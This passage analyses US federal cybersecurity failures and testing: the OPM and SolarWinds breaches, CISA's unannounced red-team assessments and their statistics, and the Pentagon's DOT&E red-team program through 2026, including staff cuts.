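Some other weaknesses probably made no difference. OPM had not encrypted the stolen data, including Social Security numbers. FCW's *Lawmakers rip OPM's 'failure'* (2015) reported that Andy Ozment, a cybersecurity official at the Department of Homeland Security, said encryption would not have protected the data. The attackers had the privileges of authorized users, so the system would have decrypted the files for them.

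### Why OPM was the victim

The login finding was less prominent at the time than it looks in hindsight. It was one of 29 recommendations in the fiscal 2014 audit, and the auditors applied their most serious label, "material weakness", to the missing authorizations instead. A reader in November 2014 would probably have expected the missing authorizations to matter most. With that many recommendations, an investigator could match almost any breach to one of them.

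Other agencies had similar problems. GAO has listed federal information security as a government-wide high-risk area since 1997. Two days after the OPM audit, *FISMA 2014* (2014), by the Transportation Department's inspector general, reported "significant weaknesses" at that department, which had 458 computer systems. Auditors did not use identical tests at every agency, so OPM is hard to rank precisely. But so many agencies had serious findings that OPM's would not have made it stand out.

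Spending does not clearly separate OPM from other agencies either. Budget figures reproduced by the House Oversight Committee show that OPM spent about $7 million a year on cybersecurity from fiscal 2013 to 2015, the lowest of the listed agencies in 2015. However, the Small Business Administration spent about $5 million a year in fiscal 2013 and 2014, and the Environmental Protection Agency spent about the same as OPM in 2014. OPM differed because it held unusually valuable data for a small agency. Its spending came to about 33 cents a year for each person in the stolen background files.

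The attackers seem to have chosen targets more for the data they held than for their audit records. KeyPoint and another background-investigation contractor, USIS, also suffered major breaches. The intruders had access to the overall environment at the Interior data center, but Interior's chief information officer told the House Oversight Committee in June 2015 that investigators had found no evidence of theft beyond OPM's data. The investigation was still under way, so other data may have been taken, but the finding is consistent with an attacker who wanted particular files and would use any route to reach them.

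The best warning came from a real attack rather than an audit. OPM discovered that intrusion in March 2014, about four months before the theft of background files began. It showed that OPM was a target and indicated what the attackers wanted. The committee argued, reasonably, that OPM could have significantly delayed or reduced the theft by requiring smart cards at that point.

The committee's report, *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), concluded more broadly that the breach was preventable and that OPM's leaders had failed to heed their inspector general. According to Robinson (2016), in *The final word on the OPM breach?*, Republican staff wrote the report and the committee's Democrats rejected at least parts of it. It is still plausible that OPM could have prevented much of the damage, because the auditors had identified a weakness that very probably helped the attackers, and OPM had more than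 a year to fix it. But the auditors' finding fails the third condition because, although it diagnosed OPM's security well, it was a poor predictor of which agency's data would be stolen.

### The poisoned SolarWinds update

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that administrators use to monitor their networks. Attackers, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into the company's systems and inserted malicious code into Orion while SolarWinds was building an update. SolarWinds then signed the update with its digital certificate, which is supposed to show customers that software is genuine. Thousands of organizations installed the update in 2020.

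The hidden code waited for up to two weeks before contacting a server that the attackers controlled. The attackers ignored most of the organizations they could now reach, but they stole credentials and read email in a much smaller group that included nine federal agencies. FireEye, a security company that was also a victim, discovered the campaign in December 2020.

DOT&E's fiscal 2021 chapter, *Cyber Assessment Program*, says the SolarWinds attackers used novel techniques and erased signs of their presence, which gave them months of access. But their basic route, a tampered software update, was not new. The destructive NotPetya malware had spread in 2017 through a tampered update to Ukrainian accounting software.

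An ordinary audit would have been a poor guide to which agencies were at risk from the SolarWinds intrusion. Auditors criticize agencies for installing updates late, as they did at OPM, but an agency that had not installed its Orion updates in spring 2020 would have avoided the malicious code. Prompt updates are still good practice, because attackers exploit old flaws far more often than they insert malicious code into new software.

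### Three possible warnings about SolarWinds

The first possible warning concerned EINSTEIN, which checks internet traffic to and from civilian agencies. In June 2015, Ozment told the House Oversight Committee that it worked like a guard checking cars against a watch list. He said it would never block every threat and that agencies also needed tools to monitor activity inside their networks. EINSTEIN had just played a key part in identifying the theft of OPM's data at Interior, a job a watch list can do well once investigators know what to look for.

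In 2016, GAO compared EINSTEIN's signatures, the patterns it searches for, with a selection of known software vulnerabilities and found that they covered only a small share. This finding has little to do with SolarWinds, because the malicious update did not get into agencies by exploiting a known vulnerability. A system that covered every known vulnerability could still have let it through.

GAO's more relevant criticism was that EINSTEIN did not look for departures from normal network behavior. The SolarWinds attackers benefited from this, since their server was not on the watch list. But behavioral monitoring might not have caught them either, because they disguised their traffic as Orion's own. The warning also fails the third condition, because EINSTEIN served civilian agencies in general and no one could have told from its limits which of them the attackers would choose.

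GAO's review of supply-chain practices at 23 civilian agencies came closer to identifying the weakness behind SolarWinds. GAO found that none of the agencies had fully adopted all of the basic practices it checked for, such as a process for reviewing suppliers, and that most had adopted none. But it published the review on December 15, 2020, two days after the SolarWinds campaign became public. Agencies had received a restricted version in October, when the malicious update had already been in use for months.

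Better supplier reviews might not have helped much. The attackers changed the software inside SolarWinds, and the update carried a genuine signature. A questionnaire about the company's security could have raised concerns, but it would probably not have revealed the malicious code. Nearly every agency had these failures, so they could not distinguish the nine breached agencies from the rest.

Red teams had provided better evidence about what would happen after the break-in. Like the SolarWinds attackers, Pentagon teams had often used stolen credentials to blend in, and they had shown that intruders could use one compromised organization to get into another.

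These findings did not include the route the SolarWinds attackers took, through a software supplier. DOT&E acknowledged after SolarWinds that the Pentagon's red teams could not routinely imitate the most sophisticated attackers. The teams had too little time on the network, limited tools and unrealistic rules, and contracts with cloud providers kept them from independently testing the providers' infrastructure. The military tests also covered different networks from those of the nine civilian agencies. CISA could not hunt for threats on civilian networks without advance notice until Congress authorized it in January 2021.

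None of the three warnings predicted the SolarWinds intrusions. GAO and the red teams had described general weaknesses that made such an attack easier to carry out and harder to notice, but they had not identified Orion or the agencies that would suffer most. In 2021, CISA told Senator Ron Wyden that blocking Orion servers' outgoing internet connections would have neutralized the malware, though it cautioned that this was not practical for every agency. A red team could have run a more specific test before the attack by starting with control of an agency's Orion server and trying to contact an outside computer. The results would have varied by agency, unlike EINSTEIN's limits or the nearly universal supply-chain failures.

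## CISA's red-team assessments, 2021 to 2026

In January 2021, a few weeks after the SolarWinds campaign became public, Congress let CISA hunt for threats and weaknesses in federal civilian networks without telling the agencies first. CISA has since used this authority to run unannounced red-team assessments. Its published accounts each describe one attack from beginning to end, which the Pentagon test office's public reports rarely do.

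### Testing with and without notice

CISA's authority for unannounced tests comes from 44 U.S.C. 3553(b)(7), which, by CISA's summary, lets it look for threats and vulnerabilities in federal systems "with or without advance notice to or authorization from agencies". A Pentagon red team, by contrast, needs permission for each event. Even when a CISA test is unannounced, some people at the tested agency may know about it. In the 2023 test described below, the red team was in touch with trusted agents soon after it broke in.

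CISA tests infrastructure operators under 6 U.S.C. 652(c)(5) and 659(c)(6), which let it provide technical help on request. Some of the operator's staff agree on the outline of the test beforehand, and the operator's trusted agents can choose the targets. Operators that request a test probably take security more seriously than those that don't, so the results may make operators in general look better defended than they are. Federal agencies can't opt out in the same way, but CISA chooses which ones to test, so those results aren't a random sample either.

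### The SILENTSHIELD attack of 2023

In a SILENTSHIELD assessment, CISA imitates a nation-state attack over a long period without announcing it, then works with the defenders. In early 2023 it began one against a large civilian agency, which it did not name. The red team sought domain compromise, meaning control of the central accounts that govern an organization's Windows network, and looked for routes into other organizations.

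The team first got in through a public web server with a known flaw in its Oracle software, which the agency had left unpatched for three months. The team promptly warned the trusted agents, but the agency took more than two weeks to patch the server. About two weeks after the break-in, code for exploiting the flaw appeared in a popular free attack toolkit, so the server may still have been vulnerable when much less skilled attackers could break in. CISA found that an unknown third party had also exploited the flaw, but did not make clear whether this happened at the agency or elsewhere. The agency did not thoroughly investigate the affected servers, where it would have found traces of the red team.

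The server was in a part of the network running the Solaris operating system. Old backup files that any user could read held a privileged account's hashed password, which was weak enough to crack with a common word list. Most Solaris servers had the same set of accounts, so this login let the team move through much of that network. Administrators had changed the password on some servers, which kept the team from controlling them at first. The team then captured the password that the agency's vulnerability scanner used to log in to each server with high privileges, and this gave the team control of every Solaris server.

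The team wanted to move from there into the Windows network but had no working Windows login. It later found several Windows accounts with weak passwords and showed that anyone with Windows credentials could cross between the two networks. CISA judged that an attacker who kept guessing passwords would probably have got into the Windows network.

The team gained access sooner through phishing. It chose employees who regularly dealt with the public, and one of them opened a malicious file. From that person's workstation, the team could read a shared folder where a former employee had left a file of usernames and passwords. Two of the privileged accounts in the file had kept the same passwords for more than eight years. The agency's identity management system blocked some common ways of misusing stolen credentials, but nobody had enrolled these two accounts in it.

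The team was able to finish compromising the domain because server administrators and domain administrators sometimes logged in through the same machines. The team took over one of these machines, waited for a domain administrator to log in, and used that session to copy the credentials for the entire domain. It could then reach some of the agency's most important servers, none of which had noticeable extra protection.

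The agency's network also had trust relationships with other federal civilian organizations, so the networks accepted some of each other's logins. The team cracked a password at one partner, but the account had too few privileges to be useful. That partner trusted another organization, where the team cracked the password of a powerful administrative account and gained access to a machine. According to CISA, ordinary audits rarely test such routes because the networks have different owners and legal agreements. Pentagon red teams had shown the same danger in fiscal 2018.

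### Five months without an alarm

Five months into the assessment, the red team told the security operations center, which monitors the agency's networks, about the attack. By then, the team had begun using a wider range of tools, including less sophisticated ones, to attract attention, but the agency had not asked CISA whether any suspicious activity was part of a test and did not appear to be investigating.

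Five months is an imperfect measure of dwell time, the time an intruder stays in a network before someone finds or removes the intruder. The count starts when the assessment began, before the team got in, so the team spent somewhat less than five months inside. But the intrusion ended only because the team announced itself, and a real intruder might have stayed much longer.

CISA wrote that the team "remained undetected" throughout this phase, but its own account shows that defenders noticed signs of the intrusion. Software that watches individual computers for malicious activity quarantined several of the team's tools, including the first phishing file, but staff did not always review its alerts. System administrators spent weeks investigating strange behavior on the network, and the security operations center did not know about it. The red team could see administrators examining its Solaris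 tools, so it moved the tools and carried on.

The agency's forensics staff also wrote a report on the original Solaris break-in, possibly because CISA had warned the agency about the server. The report left out the administrators' investigation and did not adequately describe how far the intruder had spread. CISA did not date all of these events, so some may have happened after the team announced itself. Still, different people at the agency had evidence of an intrusion, and nobody combined it.

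Poor records made this harder. The agency kept many logs for only 60 to 90 days, so by the end of five months it had probably deleted some evidence of the first break-in. Hardware failures and limited network capacity left other gaps, and some important data went into long-term storage before anyone analyzed it. Defenders did not monitor one type of outgoing traffic because they believed their parent organization was doing so. Some of the agency's policies also collected so much useless data that they slowed investigators down, so more logging alone would not have been enough.

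The defenders also concentrated on tools they already knew. When they found one of the red team's programs, they wrote a rule that caught several similar copies but none of the six other kinds of remote-control software the team was using. They were used to the agency's internal red team and had become good at detecting its usual methods. An organization that always hires the same testers could easily make the same mistake.

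Some problems were organizational. Separate IT teams controlled different security tools, so the security operations center could not quickly change the detection rules. Investigators discussed their work through accounts on the network the red team had taken over. They also collected evidence on the compromised machines, where the red team could watch them and could have tampered with the evidence.

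### Three months of joint repair

The team worked with the agency for the next three months, meeting weekly with senior technical staff. It withheld the names of its files and the addresses of its servers so that the defenders would have to find the intrusion from its behavior. CISA reports "measurable improvements" in response times but does not give figures.

The repairs are better documented. The agency removed more than 30% of its service accounts, which programs use to log in, because it didn't need them. It later changed over 85% of service account passwords. It also rebuilt groups of servers from scratch and introduced ways to detect and stop unusual connections from servers to the internet. CISA lists all of these as strengths, but the agency made them in response to the attack. The best defense in place before the attack was probably the identity management system, which forced the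 team to look for ways around it.

These changes should make the same attack much harder, but they are less certain to help the agency notice a different one. The best test would be another unannounced attack by a team with unfamiliar methods, and CISA does not report carrying one out.

### Two infrastructure operators that asked for a test

CISA has also published detailed accounts of tests at two unnamed operators of critical infrastructure. Each test lasted about three months. In both, the red team first tried to reach sensitive business systems without being caught, then deliberately set off 13 events that should have provoked a response. CISA (2023) describes a 2022 test at a large organization with sites across the country, and CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in November 2024, describes the other.

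| | February 2023 advisory | November 2024 advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Phishing, which worked on 2 of the first 7 targets | A web shell that someone else had left on a server, after phishing failed |
| Domain compromise | Yes | Yes, about two weeks after entry |
| Main objectives | Two sensitive business systems | Sensitive business systems, then the network of industrial devices |
| Result | Reached neither | Reached some business systems, but not the industrial devices |
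| What stopped the team | A login check at one system and lack of time at the other | The team found no route to the devices |
| Noticed during the main attack | Nothing, as far as CISA could tell | Much of the activity on Linux machines, but little on Windows |

Both operators had done some things well. At the one in the 2023 advisory, the team searched more than three million internet addresses and found no easy way in, so it turned to phishing. It also failed to crack any of the passwords for 610 service accounts there, or any of the 115 it tried at the other operator. The federal agency in the SILENTSHIELD test did much worse on passwords. The difference would fit with volunteers for tests being better defended, but three cases are too few to establish that.

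Strong service account passwords did not prevent domain compromise, because both operators had misconfigured some servers to store the login tickets of everyone who connected to them. An intruder who controlled one of these servers could impersonate those people. The red team found this setting on 52 machines at one operator and 42 at the other, and used it to take over both domains. CISA comments that getting into these central systems is not unusual in its tests, but that defenders who can secure and monitor them quickly are rare.

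The 2023 assessment is good evidence that multifactor authentication can still protect a system after attackers compromise the domain. The red team controlled workstations connected to one of its two targets and had found what looked like working passwords, but a multifactor prompt blocked it, and it ran out of time before it could try to bypass the prompt. It also had what CISA considered a viable plan for reaching the other target. The team reached neither target, but that result makes the operator look somewhat safer than it was.

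The operator had applied some of its other rules unevenly. Many users could log in without a smart card, and the team relied on their accounts to spread. Users apparently had to change their passwords every 60 days, but the team recorded one user's keystrokes during a change and saw that the user changed only the last character, which an auditor could have counted as compliance.

The web shell in the 2024 case was probably left over from the operator's own vulnerability disclosure program, which let outsiders look for flaws. A web shell is a program on a server that lets someone run commands through a web connection. The operator's security staff had warned managers about outdated software on the server, and the managers had accepted the risk. The staff then set up the disclosure program, and a participant exploited the flaw. This persuaded managers to support a protective firewall, but staff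 set it to monitor attacks without blocking them. The operator neither repaired the server properly nor checked for what the outsiders had left behind.

The defenders began finding the team's activity only after CISA reported both the flaw and the web shell to the operator, so the case provides little evidence of whether they would have noticed the break-in themselves. They then did well on the Linux machines. Over several weeks they cut the team back to four machines and delayed its progress toward many of the business systems. They also noticed someone using an important administrative key at unusual times. To remove a real attacker from that server, they would have had to shut it down, which would have stopped hundreds of other systems.

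Eventually the team and the operator's trusted agents agreed that the defenders would stop blocking the attack and only report what they saw. The team had reached some business systems by then. CISA does not give a clear date for the agreement, so it's hard to tell how many of the later successes depended on it.

The industrial devices matter most in this case because an attacker who controlled them might cause physical damage. The team got into a database that received readings from the devices, and could have altered information that the operator used to make decisions. It also opened a screen for monitoring system status and alarms, but had little time left and went no further. The separation between the office network and the devices held during the test, but a more patient attacker might have found a way across.

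### Responses to the deliberate alarms

The 13 deliberate events included creating an administrator's account, sending out a gigabyte of fake sensitive data and displaying simulated ransomware. They were nearly the same at both operators, so the results are at least roughly comparable.

The operator in the 2023 advisory did not respond to ten of the red team's attempts to provoke a response. In other cases, staff isolated a computer that was collecting information about the network, antivirus software deleted a well-known malicious file, and four users reported the ransomware. CISA's own list of these events contradicts its summary, where it wrote that the organization had not detected the team even when the team tried to provoke a response.

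The other operator responded to more of the events. By a count of the reactions CISA lists, staff or users responded to four events, automatic systems alone dealt with another four, and five drew no response on the first attempt. One of those five was the creation of a powerful domain account. The operator had an alert for this, but someone had disabled it. After the team pointed this out, staff turned the alert on and it worked. The team could not see all of the operator's responses, so the operator may have responded to more events than this count shows.

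Some responses came too late or had little effect. When the team tried to send out the gigabyte of data, a proxy probably blocked it. The team then sent the data in smaller pieces, and the operator did not cut off the connection until hours later. Only two of nine users reported the ransomware, and five others probably just restarted their computers.

### Yearly statistics

CISA also conducts many shorter tests, called risk and vulnerability assessments, for federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators. According to CISA (2022), these can include penetration testing, phishing, wireless tests and reviews of how servers are set up. The testers look for the easiest way in. CISA's yearly reports combine the results, so they cover far more organizations than the detailed accounts do.

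CISA (2020) analyzed 44 assessments from fiscal 2019. CISA (2024) reports totals of 112 for fiscal 2021 and 143 for fiscal 2023, though the 2023 figure includes assessments by the Coast Guard. CISA's accompanying charts, *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* (2024), give the fiscal 2023 total as 145.

In both years, testers succeeded most often by using valid accounts, meaning real accounts they accessed with stolen, guessed or default credentials. The table gives this technique's share at several stages of an attack.

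| Stage | Fiscal 2021 | Fiscal 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 51% | 41% |
| Keeping access | 72% | 42% |
| Gaining more privileges | 47% | 45% |
| Avoiding detection | 25% | 14% |

CISA calls these percentages success rates, but the 2023 figures for getting in must be shares of the successful attempts, because they add up to 100% across all techniques. The 2021 figures are probably shares as well. Phishing links accounted for about 26% of successful entries in fiscal 2023, but that does not show how often they worked when testers tried them. CISA's reports do not give the number of failed attempts, so readers cannot calculate how often its testers got in.

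The fall from 51% to 41% is also poor evidence that organizations were protecting their accounts better. The share would fall if another technique became more successful, or if CISA tested different kinds of organizations. CISA's *Risk and Vulnerability Assessments*, the web page that introduces the reports, warns that the sample is too small to represent the country's varied sectors rigorously.

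The Coast Guard's results are more useful because they are shares of organizations. CISA reports that in fiscal 2023, Coast Guard testers cracked hashed passwords to get into domain administrator accounts in 89% of their assessments, and that 94.4% of the organizations had default passwords. CISA does not give the number of organizations, but the percentages would fit 16 and 17 out of 18, so the group may be small. The results also cover only maritime infrastructure. Even so, the default-password figure is poor, because default passwords are among the easiest weaknesses to fix.

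### Contracts and staff since 2025

CISA lost some of its red-team capacity in early 2025. On March 10, penetration tester Christopher Chenoweth wrote that in late February the government had ended the contract he worked on. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Administration Shakes Up CISA with Staff and Funding Cuts* quotes him as saying that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting group, cut his entire red team and its support staff, affecting more than 100 people. He said it cut a second CISA red team the following week.

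CISA replied that it had not "laid off" its red team. It said that it had ended contracts to save money and remove duplicated work, that no CISA employee had lost a job, and that its red teams were continuing "without interruption". The two accounts are compatible, because Chenoweth was describing contractors and CISA was describing its own employees. CISA did not dispute that contractors had lost their work, and it did not say how many testers remained. Unless the contractors' work was redundant, CISA probably had less capacity for testing than before, but how much less is unknown.

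The wider agency also shrank. *CISA Hit By More Layoffs Amid Government Shutdown* (Harris, 2025) reported that it had lost almost 1,000 employees that year by mid-October, though that total does not show how many were testers. In February 2026, Security Management's *CISA’s Effectiveness Erodes* cited a report that almost everyone in the Stakeholder Engagement Division had been laid off. That could reduce testing indirectly, because CISA can test a private operator only if the operator asks, and it may get fewer requests with fewer staff in contact with companies.

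It is hard to tell from the publications how much testing continued. In July 2025, the newest yearly analysis on CISA's website covered fiscal 2023. CISA had published it in September 2024, almost a year after that fiscal year ended, so at the same pace the next one was not yet due.

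## Pentagon red teams from 2019 to 2026

By fiscal 2018, Pentagon red teams were finding some military networks harder to enter but were also losing experienced members to private employers. Both trends continued into the 2020s. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reported on them each year in its chapters on the Cyber Assessment Program. These public chapters give the number of activities the program carried out but still no success rates. The commands receive detailed findings in classified reports.

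| Fiscal year | All assessments | Assessments of mission effects in exercises | Persistent operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 44 | 12 | 6 |
| 2020 | 33 | 9 | 6 |
| 2021 | 45 | 12 | 6 |
| 2022 | 49 | 13 | 6 |
| 2023 | 50 | 15 | Not in the total |
| 2024 | 78 | 15 | 8 |
| 2025 | 72 | 16 | 6 |

The activities listed in DOT&E's *FY19 Cybersecurity* add up to 44, but DOT&E's *FY20 Cybersecurity* gave the total for fiscal 2019 as 46. The exercise figure for 2020 is the number of major exercises DOT&E named. The 2023 total, from DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for that year, leaves out persistent operations, which are attacks that last for months.

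The pandemic caused the fall in 2020 and also cut the number of acquisition programs that had cyber tests from 36 to 23. Much of the rise after 2022 came from special projects and from assessments of the military's own ability to attack, while the number of exercises barely changed. For example, DOT&E's *FY 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 15 assessments of how commands plan offensive cyber operations, up from two in fiscal 2022.

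### Stolen passwords in fiscal 2019

In fiscal 2019, red teams used stolen credentials to move across networks, gain more privileges and take important military information "at will", according to DOT&E. They helped the opposing forces in exercises use this information, which showed how an enemy could severely degrade US missions. Weak passwords and login systems were among the three most common kinds of vulnerability, as in fiscal 2015.

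DOT&E saw very few cases in which defenders quickly detected an intrusion and responded effectively. It also saw very few units recover from an attack, but this is weaker evidence of their ability. Most exercises did not allow red teams to cause major damage, and recovery could take longer than the exercise.

### Networks that kept red teams out

Results improved over the next few years, at least in some places. In fiscal 2021, DOT&E reported that red teams had difficulty degrading missions where well-trained people actively defended a network that used zero-trust methods. It had also reviewed exercises from fiscal 2014 through 2020 and found that intruders were especially hard to detect while they moved through a network looking for their objective.

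The clearest success came a year later. According to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for fiscal 2022, staff at the combatant commands had strengthened their headquarters networks so much that in at least two commands, red teams could not break in, or could not move around when given access. The second result is particularly valuable because defenses inside the network used to be the weakest.

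DOT&E did not name the two commands or describe the skill of the attackers. It judged that defenses had improved against low- and mid-level threats, and it wrote in the same chapter that red teams "routinely breach network perimeters". The headquarters networks were probably exceptional. Smaller organizations often relied on protections run by a higher-level organization, and did not know when those protections had failed.

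In fiscal 2023 the program assessed nine combatant commands and four military services. DOT&E reported that outer defenses were effective at most of them, and that several commands had become better at detecting attacks and responding quickly. As a result, defenders stopped red teams from reaching their objectives in more events than before. But teams that got inside were "generally successful", and this harmed the missions. Local defenders varied widely in training and resources, and the organizations that supported a command were often easier targets than its headquarters.

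These findings are compatible with the good results of fiscal 2022, because a few headquarters could have had strong internal defenses while most other networks still relied on keeping attackers out. DOT&E considered that approach weak, since a persistent adversary would very probably get past any boundary given enough time.

### Attacks that last for months

An ordinary exercise gives a red team one or two weeks. Persistent cyber operations, which grew out of the year-round attacks that began at Pacific Command in fiscal 2015, let a team study a network slowly and avoid attention. The team can then hand its access to a second red team, which plays the enemy during an exercise. The first team reports critical weaknesses immediately, so the network's owner can start fixing them before the exercise ends.

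An exercise team that takes over existing access starts inside the network, so its success is poor evidence about the outer defenses. The handover is still realistic, because a foreign intelligence service preparing for a war would try to get in long before the fighting started.

In fiscal 2019, DOT&E reported that persistent teams had found several critical vulnerabilities that earlier assessments had missed. In the largest operation DOT&E has described, in fiscal 2023, three red teams worked for about six months in several parts of the world to support exercises at Indo-Pacific Command and Transportation Command. Planners used intelligence about real attackers to choose specific targets. Transportation Command had stopped a red team in the same exercise series, Turbo Challenge, in fiscal 2014. DOT&E did not publish whether the command did as well against the longer attack, which would have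 been a much harder test.

DOT&E reported that by fiscal 2025, persistent teams were using access gained at commands around the world to prepare attacks in other regions. This can reveal weaknesses that no single command would find by testing its own network.

The program has never had enough people to do this everywhere. In fiscal 2021, DOT&E admitted that its operations were more "part-time" than persistent because it had too few planners and operators. Two years later, it planned to make every combatant command eligible for a persistent operation each year. The six operations it listed for fiscal 2025 covered five commands and the Air Force.

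Getting permission for persistent operations can be slow, as it was in missile defense. By fiscal 2022, persistent teams were testing the Missile Defense Agency's development networks, which would not operate the defenses in a war. Congress then told the department to plan persistent operations for missile defense systems and networks. By the end of fiscal 2024, the agency and DOT&E had agreed on an approval process and a phased plan. None of the six operations listed for fiscal 2025 was at the agency.

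### Attacks through radio signals

Most red-team attacks target ordinary computer networks, which use the same protocols as the internet, but weapons also receive data through antennas. In a radio-enabled cyberattack, the attacker puts malicious data into a radio transmission. If the data reaches an aircraft's data bus, the shared connection its components use to exchange messages, the attacker may be able to disrupt equipment that has no internet connection.

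In fiscal 2022 and again the next year, DOT&E warned that "relatively simple" attacks of this kind could cause major disruptions, as exercises and a small number of weapons tests had shown. Its main published example is the transponder that identifies an aircraft as friendly. An enemy who manipulated its messages might cause US forces to mistake a friendly aircraft for a hostile one, or the reverse.

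It is unclear how many of these disruptions came from a live attack. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E developed ways to reproduce the effects safely in aircraft flying in exercises, and added effects based on "potential" attacks. Simulating these effects is a good test of how crews cope with a faulty transponder, but it does not show whether an enemy could cause the fault. Answering that depends on technical work that DOT&E has not published.

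Pentagon spokesperson Jeff Jurgensen told DefenseScoop that radio attacks become more attractive to an adversary as the department's ground networks improve, "despite the added difficulty of such attacks". He and DOT&E could both be right. The malicious signal may be simple to produce once someone has found a weakness in the receiver, but finding the weakness and getting a transmitter close enough could be hard.

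The Pentagon's work on zero trust will do little about this problem, because it protects data on ordinary networks. In fiscal 2022, DOT&E called the lack of defenses against radio attacks and direct attacks on weapons a significant shortfall. It recommended that ships, aircraft and combat vehicles have systems to warn their crews of a cyberattack, which they might otherwise mistake for an ordinary fault.

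### The gap between red teams and real adversaries

Red teams became busier in these years, but many did not become more capable. DOT&E listed eight certified red teams in fiscal 2019. Most operated at the moderate threat level or below, and none could routinely imitate an advanced nation state. Several teams had lost so much skill that DOT&E could no longer use them effectively, and they were at risk of losing their certification.

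Pay was a large part of the problem. During the pandemic, private employers offered the best operators high salaries and the chance to work from home, which is difficult to match in a job that involves classified networks. By fiscal 2023 the teams had lost many of their mid-level and most senior members, and DOT&E expected that replacing them would take many years. To make up for part of the loss, it used a pool of experts from national laboratories, universities and companies. Demand for this pool almost doubled in fiscal 2024.

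Better tools have helped somewhat. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E sponsored software that alters the recognizable features of a red team's tools so that virus scanners are less likely to catch them. The next year it introduced a program that automatically records operators' actions during an attack, and estimated that this halved the work of mapping those actions. It was also experimenting with large language models to help develop red-team tools and to find trends across several hundred past assessments.

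The gap is also partly outside the teams' control, because intelligence about the most advanced attackers is often so highly classified that most assessment teams can't fully learn what they are supposed to imitate. A 2021 comparison of red teams with advanced attackers also found that the teams often lacked a plan for a whole campaign, from the first break-in to the effect on a mission.

Exercise rules are another obstacle. In 2021, DOT&E warned that gentle exercises gave everyone a false sense of confidence. In 2022, ten years after the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs ordered realistic attacks in major exercises, DOT&E reviewed the results. Most exercises allowed some attacks, but commanders seldom permitted effects that would seriously strain leaders and operators, because they prioritized other training. DOT&E concluded that it had limited data on whether forces could keep operating under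 attack by an advanced adversary.

The systems that carry orders to nuclear forces are too important for red teams to attack freely, and they have too little spare capacity to support testing and normal operations at once. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E was therefore paying for a detailed virtual copy of some of the older systems, which red teams could attack without disrupting operations. Tests on a copy can reveal technical flaws, but they are less useful for learning whether the people who run the real system would notice an intruder.

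The gap makes good results harder to interpret than bad ones. If a moderately skilled team succeeds, a stronger attacker probably could have too, but a network that stops that team could still be open to an advanced one. As in fiscal 2018, weaker attackers may account for part of the improvement in fiscal 2023, but probably not all of it, because DOT&E also saw defenders detect and respond to attacks more quickly at several commands.

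### What commands fixed

In an audit published on March 13, 2020, the Defense Department's inspector general examined whether components had acted to correct problems that red teams had found, according to Inside Defense. DOT&E's public chapters give no overall repair rate, but they describe several cases.

DOT&E reported that by fiscal 2020 the program had held 65 events devoted to fixing problems. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E wrote that commands "almost always" did better in later assessments. This is encouraging, but DOT&E was judging its own program, and a command that has fixed the routes one team used may still have other routes open. DOT&E also found that commands that regularly trained under cyberattack could better sustain their missions, though they may already have been better prepared.

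One of the best-documented repairs came early in the pandemic, when the department quickly set up a system for working from home. A persistent red team found configuration errors in it that could have let an attacker into the commands' unclassified networks. The team reported the errors to US Cyber Command, and the department's chief information officer issued instructions for fixing them. A short annual exercise would probably have found the errors much later, especially since the pandemic had stopped most travel.

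Testing has also changed what the department buys. The Joint Regional Security Stacks were sets of equipment for protecting military networks. In fiscal 2019, DOT&E complained that the department had kept installing them on its unclassified network although several assessments had found that they did not help against realistic attacks. Poor results in a later test of the version for the secret-level network contributed to a decision to shut down the existing equipment on that network and delay further installations until fiscal 2023. Testers also found several problems in Tanium, a product for protecting individual computers, and the developer delivered an improved version. By fiscal 2020 it was helping to protect more than two million of the department's computers.

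These cases show that red-team findings can lead to action, but DOT&E probably had more reason to publish its successes than to report repairs that were never made. Some problems can't be fixed with an update, and in fiscal 2019 DOT&E judged that the department could probably never install every update in time, because attackers can learn to exploit most new vulnerabilities within 30 days. It recommended using realistic attacks to decide which flaws mattered most to a mission and fixing those first.

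### The 2025 staff cut

In January 2025, Raymond O'Toole, the test office's acting director, wrote that the need for testing was, if anything, growing, but that the testing workforce could not realistically keep growing to match. On May 27, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff and eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law. The office lost more than half its people.

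The office also stopped overseeing many weapons programs. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported GAO's finding that the office removed 90 of the 173 programs on its list. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* counted 99 removals, from a longer list. The staff cut did not cause all of these removals, because the department had canceled or merged some programs. The office decided that others no longer needed its oversight.

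GAO's criticism of DOT&E's remaining capacity is more worrying. In *Weapon Systems Testing*, published on June 30, 2026, GAO found that the cuts had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. Breaking Defense reported gaps in fields such as electronic warfare, which is closely related to the radio attacks that DOT&E had been warning about. GAO also asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee classified programs and those on a faster acquisition route.

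GAO examined weapons oversight, so its findings are only indirect evidence about the Cyber Assessment Program. That program may have had some protection because Congress had directed the test office to run it. Also, most of its red teams belong to the military services, and many of its assessors work for test agencies and research centers. But the test office pays for these teams and directs their work, so a smaller staff there could still limit what they do.

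DOT&E (2026) reported to Congress in March 2026 that the program carried out some assessment activity at every combatant command in fiscal 2025. In nine missions to test physical security, teams found weaknesses at multiple facilities that gave them a way into networks. DOT&E also reported that Strategic Command had become measurably better at combining data from sensors on several nuclear command networks, but gave no figures.

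Navy ships also reported more incidents when red teams attacked them, which is usually a good sign in these tests because the attacks are real and crews are supposed to report them. DOT&E still found deficiencies in how ships classified and reported incidents, and it was still seeking approval for a wider range of cyberattacks in exercises.

DOT&E had too little data to judge whether US Cyber Command's tools for cyber operations worked together or could withstand an attack, and it repeated recommendations from the two previous years.

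The 72 assessments in fiscal 2025 are weak evidence that the cut did not affect the program. The order came eight months into the fiscal year, when teams had probably finished or planned most of that year's work. The fiscal 2026 report will be the first to cover a full year with the smaller staff.

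## Government testing of networks that private companies own

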